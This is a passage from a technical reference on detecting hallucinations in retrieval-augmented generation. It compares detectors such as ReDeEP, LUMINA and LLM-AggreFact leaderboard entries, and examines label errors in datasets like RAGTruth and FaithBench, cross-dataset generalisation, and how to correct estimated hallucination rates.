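In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores on faithful responses than on hallucinated ones. On RAGTruth, the better of ReDeEP's two versions reached an AUC of 0.746 for Llama-2-7B, 0.824 for Llama-2-13B and 0.752 for Llama-3-8B, all of which are now obsolete models. RAGAS, which reads only the text, got 0.729 on the Llama-2-7B responses.

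ReDeEP's users have to choose heads and layers for each model and dataset. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) avoids this by replacing both of ReDeEP's scores. To measure use of the context, it runs the model over the same question and answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, and compares the model's predictions for each next token. If swapping the documents hardly changes the predictions, the model was hardly using the retrieved documents. The comparison uses maximum mean discrepancy, a distance measure that accounts for similarity between tokens, so a shift to a near-synonym counts for less than a shift to an unrelated word.

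For parametric knowledge, LUMINA measures how late the model settles on its prediction. Let p be the probability that the last layer gives to its top choice, pₗ the probability that layer l gives to the same token, and Hₗ the entropy (uncertainty) of layer l's prediction. The score is

Σ l · (1 − min(pₗ / p, 1)) / Σ (l / Hₗ),

summed over every layer except the last. If layer 20 gives the token a probability of 0.1 and the last layer gives it 0.8, layer 20 adds 20 × (1 − 0.125) = 17.5 to the top of the fraction. A high score means that later layers were still changing the prediction, which Yeh and colleagues interpret as the model adding knowledge of its own. They subtract the context score from this one, with equal weights.

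They also tested whether the scores measure what they are supposed to. As expected, the context score was higher when the model had written its answer with documents than without them, and the knowledge score was lower. These are the AUCs for detection:

| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: LUMINA | HalluRAG: ReDeEP | HalluRAG: LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.727 | 0.765 | 0.677 | 0.915 |
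| Llama-2-13B | 0.806 | 0.857 | 0.765 | 0.917 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.750 | 0.745 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.762 | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.990 |

The large gains are on HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o produced the labels, and people then verified them. Judging from the published precision and recall, these results come from only 79 responses per model, of which 10 to 20 were hallucinated. For Llama-2-7B, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty did almost as well as LUMINA (0.910).

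Neither method strictly needs the model that wrote the answer. LUMINA also worked when an open model read responses from other models, including GPT-4. CORTEX, by Furumai and colleagues, uses an open model in this way to check closed models' answers word by word. It runs the open model over the answer with and without the documents, and a trained classifier examines how the model's internal state changes at each token. A later word may depend on the documents only through earlier words of the answer, so CORTEX also estimates how much of the change came through those earlier words. It located hallucinated tokens better than five other methods on both datasets and with all three open models tested.

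A more basic problem is that a model can draw heavily on a passage and still misrepresent it, as in RAGTruth's ultrasound example. Shen's results for GPT-4 suggest that this problem may matter more for stronger models.

### Scores that depend on the dataset

In September 2025, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, showed that much of ReDeEP's score on RAGTruth could come from telling the corpus's tasks apart. They calculated its AUC separately for each task, using the responses from Llama-2-7B:

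| Task | Responses with a hallucination | ReDeEP's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp overviews | 86% | 0.395 |
| Questions | 52% | 0.636 |
| News summaries | 46% | 0.577 |
| All tasks together | 62% | 0.732 |

An AUC over all tasks includes many comparisons between responses from different tasks. Because most of the Yelp overviews contain errors, a detector gets many of those comparisons right just by giving overviews higher scores. A rule that flags every overview and nothing else has an AUC of 0.712, close to ReDeEP's, although it ignores the content of the responses. The overviews are also easy to recognise from the model's internal state, since their prompts contain structured data. A simple classifier identified them perfectly from Llama-2-7B's internal state.

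The same objection applies to LUMINA's results on RAGTruth, which also pool the tasks. Yeh and colleagues confirmed that the knowledge score is higher for Yelp overviews than for summaries. This difference improves results on the pooled corpus whether or not the detector can pick out the bad overviews. In their error analysis, they found that hallucinated summaries often got low scores, and they recommend evaluating each task separately.

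Dubanowska and colleagues then tested detectors on data the detectors hadn't been trained or tuned on. With Llama-2-7B, they took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. ReDeEP's AUC was 0.516, and a simple linear classifier on the model's internal states got 0.514, both close to guessing. With Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP scored 0.622 on the Dolly dataset when tuned for it, but 0.501 with the settings chosen for RAGTruth. When they trained other detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another, AUCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.65.

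A language model labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. These labels measure correctness more directly than faithfulness, so some of the drop may come from the change in definition. That change can't explain the failures to transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks, which share annotators and guidelines. Detectors that read only text also have trouble with unfamiliar material, as LettuceDetect's score of 0.17 on code shows, but a reader can at least check the words they mark against the documents.

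Dubanowska and colleagues recommend tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another, and comparing it with simple rules such as flagging every overview. Yu, Xing and Han (2026) ran the cross-dataset test in *LatentAudit*, and their detector lost only 2 to 3 points of AUC. It measures the distance between the model's internal state over the answer and a representation of the evidence. On medical questions, it reached an AUC of 0.942 in under a millisecond, while GPT-4o as a judge reached 0.948 in about five seconds. However, they created the unfaithful cases in both datasets by replacing the retrieved documents with contradictory ones. Both datasets therefore contain the same artificial kind of error, which makes transfer between them a much easier test than transfer between RAGTruth's tasks.

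## Errors and disagreements in the human labels

The detector scores in the earlier sections are calculated as if the human labels were correct. But annotators overlook things, and careful readers sometimes disagree. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, distinguish annotation errors, where someone chooses a label for an invalid reason, from human label variation, where people have valid reasons for choosing different labels. More careful work can remove the errors but not the variation. To tell the two apart, annotators explained each label and then judged whether the explanations were valid.

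### What RAGTruth's annotators missed

Blue Guardrails' *ragtruth-plus-plus*, usually written RAGTruth++, relabels 408 answers and summaries from RAGTruth's test set. Two annotators reviewed each response independently. The original annotators had marked 86 spans in these responses, about one for every five. The new labels include 865 spans, about two per response.

Yu and colleagues relabelled nearly the whole test set, 2,675 responses including the Yelp overviews, and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model first flagged 1,546 responses (58%) where its judgment differed from the original label. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the flagged responses and settled their differences by discussion. The other responses kept their original labels. The new version has 1.68 times as many responses labelled as containing a hallucination and 3.1 times as many marked spans.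 These figures imply that roughly 60% of the responses are now labelled as containing a hallucination, up from a little over a third.

Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 new spans by type:

| Type | Share of new spans | What the context has | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 39% | Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria. | Turkey is "a common route to Syria". |
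| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 25% | An illness affected 100 people, of whom 95 were passengers and 5 were crew. | It affected "100 passengers and 5 crew". |
| Inference stated as fact | 18% | A fraternity suing for defamation would need to establish damages. | The fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm". |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 8% | The plaintiff is "Joe Doe". | The plaintiff is "John Doe". |
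| Other | 10% | – | – |

Annotators overlooked the "100 passengers" error, which is easy to miss because the number 100 is in the source but is clearly wrong once noticed. The "common route" example is less clear. If Turkey is the easiest way in, many people probably use it, and a reasonable annotator might let the phrase pass. This example comes from the largest category, so some of the increase probably reflects a stricter standard instead of missed errors, but the published figures don't separate the two.

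The labelling method may also cause people to miss errors. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, had 40 people correct 150 Chinese answers instead of highlighting the mistakes. These annotators found more errors than earlier ones who had highlighted mistakes in the same answers, and they agreed more about which words were wrong (0.756 against 0.462, where 1 is complete agreement). However, they checked the answers against real-world facts, not a supplied document. They also had Google or GPT-4o, while the earlier annotators had Wikipedia, so better tools may explain part of the difference.

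### Detector scores on the fuller labels

If the annotators missed an error, a detector that catches it is charged with a false alarm, and a detector that misses it too loses nothing. Incomplete labels therefore tend to make precision look too low and recall too high. These are the scores by response that Yu and colleagues report on the fuller labels:

| Detector | RAGTruth++: precision | Recall | F1 | RAGTruth-Enhance: precision | Recall | F1 |
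|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Vectara's HHEM | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| RT4CHART | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

On RAGTruth++, Vectara's detector was right every time it flagged a response, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the flawed ones. LettuceDetect missed slightly more. Both did better on RAGTruth-Enhance, possibly because that set includes the Yelp overviews, which contain many blatant errors. Even there, flagging every response would give an F1 of about 0.75, higher than either detector's score.

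Yu and colleagues didn't test any detector on RAGTruth's original labels, but other papers give scores for LettuceDetect. Its response-level F1 was 79.2% on the original labels and 68.1% on RAGTruth-Enhance. Its span-level precision rose from 64.9% to 72.7%, presumably because some of its apparent false alarms were real errors. Its span-level recall fell from 54.0% to 29.4%. LettuceDetect was trained on the original labels, so it probably learned not to flag the kinds of error that the annotators hadn't marked.

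The fuller labels also cast doubt on some earlier results. On the original labels, more than half of GPT-4-turbo's flags counted as false alarms. On RAGTruth++, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 86% with a single prompt. The tests used different models and prompts, but some of GPT-4-turbo's supposed false alarms were probably correct. Hallucination rates based on the original labels, such as 4% for GPT-4's answers to questions, are also probably too low.

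Many researchers still use the original labels. *LEMON*, from October 2026, uses the released spans unchanged for the older models, and a model labelled its newer responses using RAGTruth's original judging template.

### How far to trust the new labels

Groups with their own detectors did both relabelling projects. Blue Guardrails sells one, and Yu and colleagues reported that theirs, RT4CHART, scored best on the labels they had made for RAGTruth-Enhance. RT4CHART uses a language model to check claims, and the researchers also used a language model to choose which labels to reconsider. If the two models flag the same things, the new labels will favour RT4CHART.

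RT4CHART's advantage doesn't seem to depend on its developers' labels, though its exact scores might. Its F1 lead over the next-best detector is 0.12 on RAGTruth-Enhance, which its developers labelled, and 0.35 on RAGTruth++, which other people labelled.

Nobody systematically rechecked the 1,129 responses where the language model agreed with the original annotators, so errors that both missed are still there. Yu and colleagues inspected 70 of these responses and found the labels more than 98% accurate, which means at most one mistake. A sample that small can't rule out an error rate of around 5%.

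The paper also gives 1,546 as both the number of responses that the language model flagged and the number whose labels changed. Taken literally, this means the two reviewers never sided with the original annotators against the language model. The paper may be using the number loosely, but if it is accurate, the human review added much less independent judgment than the description suggests, especially since the paper doesn't mention hiding the model's verdicts from the reviewers.

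### Label errors in other datasets

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, also used language models to find suspicious labels, but their reviewers saw neither the models' verdicts nor the original labels. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets in the *TRUE* collection. Four models, each given four prompts, estimated the probability that each text was consistent with its source, and the researchers averaged the estimates. Two of the researchers then relabelled the examples where this average disagreed with the original label.

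| Dataset | Task | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summarisation | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrase | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

In one BEGIN example, the passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The reply is "She is the nominee in 2016", and the original label was inconsistent.

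These percentages correspond to 84 wrong labels in 182 disputes, so the reviewers upheld the original label slightly more often than they overturned it. This makes it less plausible that the language model in RAGTruth-Enhance had a perfect record, although the models here were older and the datasets were different. The share of disputed labels that were wrong rose to over two-thirds when the models were more than 95% confident in their disagreement.

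Correcting the labels changed the ranking of nine detectors. GPT-4 rose from third to first, and its AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on uncorrected labels, fell from second to eighth. Part of GPT-4's gain comes from the correction method, because GPT-4 was used to help choose the disputed examples and a correction could only move a label towards the models' predictions. GPT-4o was not used to choose them and its AUC still rose from 0.81 to 0.91, but many of its predictions may well match GPT-4's.

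Bad labels also make detectors worse. When Nahum and colleagues reversed the training labels that conflicted with the models' most confident predictions, detectors trained on the revised labels improved by up to 4%. Chen and colleagues likewise found that label noise hinders detection.

An earlier paper, *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023), estimated that at least 6% of the labels are wrong in AggreFact, a set of labelled news summaries that is now part of LLM-AggreFact. The estimate comes from a review of 101 summaries that were labelled consistent but that GPT-4 judged inconsistent. In 80 of them, GPT-4's explanation correctly identified an inconsistency, though it sometimes also included a mistaken point.

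That check could only find errors that people had missed, but annotators also label supported summaries as unsupported. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, reviewed disputed labels in both directions. In their sample from the part of AggreFact based on CNN articles, the number of summaries labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21, the number labelled supported rose from 47 to 62, and another 12 turned out to be ambiguous. MNBM probably has the same problem. Only about 11% of its summaries are labelled "consistent", which would be about 17 of the 160 that Nahum and colleagues sampled. They found 27 wrong labels, so around ten or more must have been on summaries that the source supported.

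### Items without a single right label

Seo and colleagues separated wrong labels from ambiguous ones in a collection of 1,749 statements from 14 datasets, including RAGTruth. Four language models checked the statements, and other models assessed their reasoning to produce a shortlist of 344 doubtful cases. Human reviewers read the shortlist and found that 6.7% of the whole collection was mislabelled and 9.1% was ambiguous. Both figures are minimums, because nobody reread the statements outside the shortlist.

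The most common cause of ambiguity was an incomplete or indirect source (38%), followed by vague wording (30%), a need for knowledge that the source doesn't include (20%) and rounding (10%). One statement about football, for example, depends on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

Removing the ambiguous statements and correcting the wrong labels moved MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter model from second to fifth among nine detectors. Newer work has begun to use the cleaned set, called ClearFacts. For example, *SEVA* (2026) tests a claim checker on it.

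*FaithBench* keeps the doubtful cases and gives them their own labels. Annotators marked spans in 750 summaries and graded each span as questionable, benign or unwanted. A questionable span is not clearly a hallucination, and people may reasonably disagree about it. A benign one clearly goes beyond the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept or even welcome it. An unwanted one either contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither supported nor true. The annotators' instructions include these examples:

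| Grade | What the passage has | What the summary has |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late. | It was almost 3 hours late. |
| Benign | President Biden visited Japan today. | Joe Biden was in Japan today. |
| Benign | 23% of a university's students are minorities, and its international students come from 90 nations. | It has a diverse student body. |
| Unwanted | People believed that the Earth was flat. | The Earth was flat. |

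Most of the 11 annotators for *FaithBench* were specialists in hallucination detection. At least two annotators labelled each summary independently, then discussed their differences. They could keep their original labels if they were confident. *FaithBench* measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.749 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations. It fell to 0.679 when benign was a third category, and to 0.582 when questionable was the third category and benign counted as consistent.

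Before the discussion, agreement could be as low as 0, so many of the first disagreements were probably oversights. Discussion also helped the two reviewers in the study by Nahum and colleagues, whose agreement rose from 75.7% to 93.2%. Untrained crowdworkers labelling text from the same datasets agreed barely more often than chance would predict. If specialists still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, another round of checking is unlikely to help. The label for such an item records only one defensible reading, and a detector that gives the other label isn't clearly wrong.

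These agreement figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary summaries, where more of the text would be clearly right. *FaithBench* favours passages with summaries that existing detectors disagreed about, and some of the passages were written to trick models.

### Whether true additions and ordinary inferences should count

How a benchmark treats the doubtful grades can change which model looks best. These are the shares of summaries with a hallucination in *FaithBench*, with each model's rank among the ten in brackets. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the rates are high because the passages are hard:

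| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% (1) | 53% (1) | 67% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% (2) | 53% (1) | 61% (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% (3) | 61% (4) | 83% (7) |
| Mistral-7B | 69% (9) | 77% (8) | 84% (8) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks almost as unreliable as Mistral-7B if every addition counts, but far better if only unwanted content does. In 21% of its summaries, the worst problem was a benign addition. The last column would badly mislead someone choosing a summariser for general readers, few of whom would object to an addition such as President Biden's first name.

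The case for counting true additions as unfaithful is that annotators often can't tell which ones are true. Under *FaithBench*'s definitions, an unsupported date is benign if it is right and unwanted if it is wrong, so the annotator has to know the correct date or look it up. In a pilot, the annotators struggled with European sports terms even in ordinary news, and the researchers removed the passages that caused trouble. With medical records or a company's private files, annotators may have no other source to check.

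The simplest solution is to report both a strict and a lenient score, as RAGTruth's "implicit_true" mark allows. A company that needs auditable answers can use the strict score, and a news app can use the lenient one.

Ordinary inferences, by contrast, don't necessarily add outside facts. Rewording a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes as "almost 3 hours" adds none, and a benchmark that penalises it encourages models to copy. But an inference can add certainty or judgment that the source lacks. In the defamation example, the source left open whether the fraternity could prove damages, but the model's output ruled this out, a difference that would matter to a reader deciding whether to sue.

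Entailment is a reasonable test here. "Almost 3 hours" passes, but "common route" doesn't, because a route can be the easiest without many people taking it. "Diverse" also fails, because the passage gives the numbers but no standard for what counts as diverse. Yet Yu and colleagues count "common route" as a hallucination, while *FaithBench* puts "diverse" in a grade it treats as acceptable when scoring detectors. A detector that treated the two inferences alike would therefore be marked wrong on one of the two datasets.

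The annotators' choices can also affect how newer models are scored. FaithJudge, which Vectara describes in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, gives its judge model examples of hallucinations that people have marked, so its scores may reflect those annotators' view of what counts as a hallucination.

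## Benchmarks that compare detectors

A detector's score on one dataset partly reflects that dataset's annotators, topics and choice of models, so researchers pool many datasets and test every detector on all of them. A pooled benchmark is a better guide than any single dataset, but a detector with a good average can still do badly on the kind of text a particular user needs to check.

### From SummaC to LLM-AggreFact

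Laban and colleagues published the first widely used pooled benchmark in 2021, together with SummaC, their sentence-by-sentence detector. The benchmark combined six sets of labelled summaries, reduced their labels to consistent or inconsistent, and scored detectors by balanced accuracy. *TRUE* followed in 2022, adding dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases, and compared detectors by AUC.

AggreFact (2023) pooled nine datasets of news summaries and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. Detectors were less accurate on summaries from newer systems, so an average over old and new summaries would have overstated their accuracy on the newer ones.

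*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact in 2024 to cover text from language models across several tasks. It kept only AggreFact's newer summaries and added eight other datasets. The makers later included RAGTruth as well, as they explain in LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The last column below gives the balanced accuracy of nimble-v4-max, a decision model from Bespoke Labs that topped the leaderboard in November 2026, as Hobbs and Hinson list it:

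| Dataset | What the detector checks | Test claims | Unsupported | Nimble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Whole summaries of news articles | 558 | 10% | 67.6% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 558 | 49% | 78.6% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Sentences from summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% | 73.3% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Sentences from summaries of council meetings | 772 | 19% | 82.4% |
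| WiCE | Wikipedia claims, against the pages they cite | 358 | 69% | 87.1% |
| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning, against Wikipedia | 1,710 | 77% | 89.0% |
| ClaimVerify | Sentences from AI search engines, against the pages they cite | 1,088 | 27% | 75.9% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from ChatGPT's answers | 1,566 | 76% | 80.2% |
| ExpertQA | Sentences from answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 60.4% |
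| LFQA | Sentences from answers to "explain like I'm five" questions | 1,911 | 41% | 89.0% |
| RAGTruth | Sentences from RAGTruth's responses | 16,371 | – | 90.5% |

TofuEval supplies two of the eleven datasets. Six language models each summarised what was said about a chosen topic in an interview or a city council meeting, and linguists labelled each sentence of the summaries.

These datasets came with different labels, which LLM-AggreFact reduces to supported or unsupported. Partly supported, contradicted and baseless claims all count as unsupported, so the leaderboard can't show whether a detector can tell a contradicted claim from a baseless one.

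Detectors also have to judge each sentence without the ones before it, even if it begins with "he" or "this". The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite such sentences so that they could stand alone. In six of the seven datasets where this applied, the rewriting changed at least a third of the claims, but GPT-4's average as a detector stayed at 75.3%, apparently because it could already infer from the documents what words like "he" referred to.

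The researchers left out HaluEval and SummEdits because those datasets contain errors that a language model was told to make. They also left out FActScore, a set of model-written biographies with natural errors and human labels. Its annotators could look for evidence in articles that a detector would not receive, so they might correctly mark a claim as supported even though the detector's documents did not support it.

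Many earlier comparisons tuned each detector's threshold separately for every dataset. This inflates the scores of detectors that need labelled examples to work on new material. LLM-AggreFact uses a single threshold instead. On its original ten datasets, the trained version of SummaC scored 71.3% with tuned thresholds and 62.1% without them, while the best MiniCheck model dropped only from 75.1% to 74.7%.

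### The leaderboard in 2026

The leaderboard averages the eleven balanced accuracies, so WiCE's 358 claims count as much as RAGTruth's 16,371. Its best detector in 2024, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, averaged 77.4%. By mid-November 2026 Nimble led with 79.5%, followed by Cloudflare's Clef (79.0%), Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev (both 78.7%) and Liquid AI's d1-ultra (78.5%).

Two points is very little progress for a period in which language models improved so much, and the labels may be part of the reason. On ExpertQA, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-4 scored 59.2% in 2024, and none of the six leading systems of 2026 scored above 60.6%. Newer models have very likely learned something useful for this task, so many of the labels are probably wrong or depend on information that the detectors don't have.

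Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, averaged 79.51% in their test, just above Nimble's 79.45%. They call the two statistically indistinguishable, and the scores on individual datasets support them. GauntletScore leads only because it scored almost nine points higher on AggreFact-CNN. On the other ten datasets, Nimble averaged 80.6% and GauntletScore 79.8%.

AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unfaithful summaries, all written by small, long-obsolete summarisers. Changing a detector's verdict on one of them moves its overall average by 0.08 points, more than the gap between the two systems. The labels are also doubtful, since Seo and colleagues overturned many of the "unsupported" ones they rechecked.

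The 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore's average is about two points wide, as large as the leaderboard's improvement since 2024. The ranking can separate good detectors from poor ones, but the order of the top few is little help in choosing among them.

### Similar averages, different verdicts

Two detectors can have nearly the same average score but flag different claims as wrong. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five detectors, all from 2024, on LLM-AggreFact's validation data. They treated the four parts of RAGTruth as separate datasets, which made 14 datasets in total. The two best detectors were Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo, with leaderboard averages of 77.4% and 76.2%.

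For each dataset, they divided the number of claims that both detectors flagged by the number that at least one flagged. If two detectors flag 100 claims each and have 60 in common, the overlap is 60 / 140, or 43%. The overlap between the top two was under 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and under 65% on 9. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what kinds of mistakes a model makes could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the detector.

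The two detectors also made different kinds of mistakes. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68.5% of the supported claims and caught 53.1% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted 53.2% and caught 66.8%. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%, but GPT-4-turbo would let more unsupported claims through and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B would raise more false alarms.

Detectors are usually worse at catching unsupported claims than at accepting supported ones. The gap is more than ten points on 9 of the 14 datasets. Newer detectors still have this weakness. The two decision models in GauntletScore each accept about 89% of supported claims and catch about 67% of unsupported ones.

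Many people use a detector to estimate how often a model hallucinates, and here the differences are startling. The table shows the estimates for one of the six models that wrote summaries for TofuEval-MediaSum:

| Labelled by | Balanced accuracy on this dataset | Unsupported sentences | Summaries with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 68.5% | 6.3% | 19.2% |
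| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.3% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 72.1% | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 68.4% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 68.8% | 31.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4-turbo and the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck have almost the same balanced accuracy, but one flagged a fifth of the summaries as faulty and the other nearly four-fifths. The estimates are further off for whole summaries because one wrong flag fails a summary and one missed error can let a faulty one pass.

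A detector that overestimates on one dataset can underestimate on another, so its bias on old data doesn't predict its bias on new data. On RAGTruth's questions, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged 26.2% of the sentences by Llama-2-70B, while the annotators had marked only 3.6%. Godbole and Jia count the difference as the detector's error because they assume that the human labels are accurate, which they list as a limitation. Given how many errors later annotators found in RAGTruth, some of the extra flags were probably right.

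A constant bias would not change how a detector ranks models, but detectors also make errors when comparing them. On the eight datasets with responses from six models, Godbole and Jia checked whether each detector found a significant difference between two models exactly when the human labels did. GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B got 20% wrong. On RAGTruth's CNN/Daily Mail summaries, for example, Llama-2-13B did clearly better than Mistral-7B according to the human labels, with 9.6% of its sentences unsupported compared with 13.5%. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's estimates were almost the same for both models, at 15.7% and 16.2%.

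These mistakes are milder than they sound, because neither detector ever rated the worse model significantly better. The detectors only sometimes missed a real difference or found one that wasn't there. The datasets are also too small to test rankings well, with at most six models and few responses from each.

### Copied wording and divided documents

Godbole and Jia found two biases that help explain the errors. The first is a tendency to accept claims that reuse the document's wording. They measured this overlap with ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also occur in the document, and sorted the claims into five groups from least to most overlap. In summaries and long answers, the detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. They also wrongly rejected supported claims more often when the claims were heavily paraphrased.

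BEGIN revealed the same weakness in older metrics. It matters more now because a good model paraphrases and draws conclusions. A developer who picks a model by its detector score may end up with the one that copies most.

The second bias affects detectors that divide a long document into chunks and check the claim against each. Godbole and Jia tested Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which can read long documents whole, with and without splitting them into 500-token chunks. With chunking, the share of supported claims it accepted on WiCE's longer documents fell from 84.4% to 63.3%. The share of unsupported claims it caught rose slightly, from 86.5% to 90.6%, because it rejected more claims overall.

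To find the claims at risk, they compared the claim's overlap with the whole document and its overlap with the best single chunk:

R2-diff = ROUGE-2(d, c) − max ROUGE-2(dₖ, c),

where c is the claim, d the document and dₖ one of its chunks. A positive value means that no chunk contains all the matching wording, which suggests that the evidence is spread out. Among these claims, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change was always rarer than 5%. R2-diff is cheap to compute, so anyone whose detector uses chunks can pick out these claims and check them by hand.

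### Correcting an estimated error rate

If people have labelled some responses, a researcher can use them to correct a detector's estimate for other responses. One method, adjusted counts, uses the detector's known error rates:

corrected rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The detector from the start of this reference flagged 25 of 100 responses when 20 of the 100 were unfaithful. Its recall was 75%, and it wrongly flagged 12.5% of the faithful responses. The formula gives (0.25 − 0.125) / (0.75 − 0.125) = 0.20, which is the true rate of unfaithful responses.

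It works less well when the error rates come from one model's responses and the correction applies to another's. Godbole and Jia tried this on RAGTruth with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, using the labels for one model to correct the estimates for the other five. They also tried moving the detector's threshold, either until the estimated rate for the labelled model was right or until balanced accuracy was highest. These are the average errors in the estimated rates, in percentage points:

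| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Adjusted counts | Threshold set to match the error rate | Threshold set for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Yelp overviews | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Matching the error rate improved every estimate. Tuning for balanced accuracy, the usual way to improve a detector, made them all worse. When unsupported claims are rare, balanced accuracy gives them as much total weight as the far more numerous supported claims, so the threshold that maximizes it may catch a few more errors but raise many false alarms.

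Adjusted counts failed mainly when the labelled model made few errors. Only 0.8% of the sentences in GPT-3.5-turbo's CNN/Daily Mail summaries were unsupported, too few to measure the detector's recall, and a correction based on those summaries was off by 65.6 points on average. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the best model.

Many individual verdicts can still be wrong after the total is corrected. Neither method removes the preference for copied wording or recovers evidence that chunking has split up.

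### Errors made to order

HaluEval's question-answering part has 20,000 items, half of them wrong answers that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote because its prompt asked for hallucinations. This makes a large dataset cheap to build. It also makes the errors easy to recognise, as Chen and colleagues showed when they compared detectors on HaluEval and on datasets with natural errors, including their own TRIVIA+:

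| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth, questions | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on each dataset | 99.6% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 34.6% | 67.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 82.5% | 61.7% | 69.4% |

The scores are response-level F1. On HaluEval, the fine-tuned detector beat the judge by 17 points. On TRIVIA+, the judge was slightly ahead, even though the researchers had given the fine-tuned detector an advantage by setting its threshold on the test data. Someone who relied on HaluEval would have paid to train a detector that did no better on TRIVIA+ than a prompted judge.

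The fine-tuned model probably learned to recognise how GPT-3.5-turbo writes when asked to be wrong. Chen and colleagues plotted the responses using an entailment model's representations of their meaning, and HaluEval's wrong answers clustered visibly apart from the right ones. In RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, right and wrong answers were mixed together. Labels based on what a model was told to do are also unreliable, because it may answer correctly when told to hallucinate or make a mistake when told to answer correctly.

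### TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ around seven requirements for a benchmark of detectors:

1. The errors occur naturally.
2. People have verified the test labels.
3. The contexts are long, as they often are in RAG.
4. The training labels include realistic mistakes.
5. The errors include both contradicted and baseless claims.
6. Several models wrote the responses.
7. The material covers several domains.

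None of the 23 earlier datasets reviewed in the TRIVIA+ paper met all seven requirements. TRIVIA+ does, but the same paper set the requirements. The fourth requirement is unusual, and TRIVIA+ meets it with deliberately flawed training labels. Teams often train detectors on cheap labels, so these test how well a detector copes with labeling errors. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels lowered Mistral-7B's F1 from 66.3% to about 63–64%.

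Long contexts are rare in such datasets because they are hard to annotate accurately. Eighteen annotators had two rounds of training with individual feedback, but a single annotator was still only about 77% accurate. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so in the first stage two people labelled each sentence, with up to four more if they disagreed. The researchers then removed the weakest annotators, and three people labelled each remaining item. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

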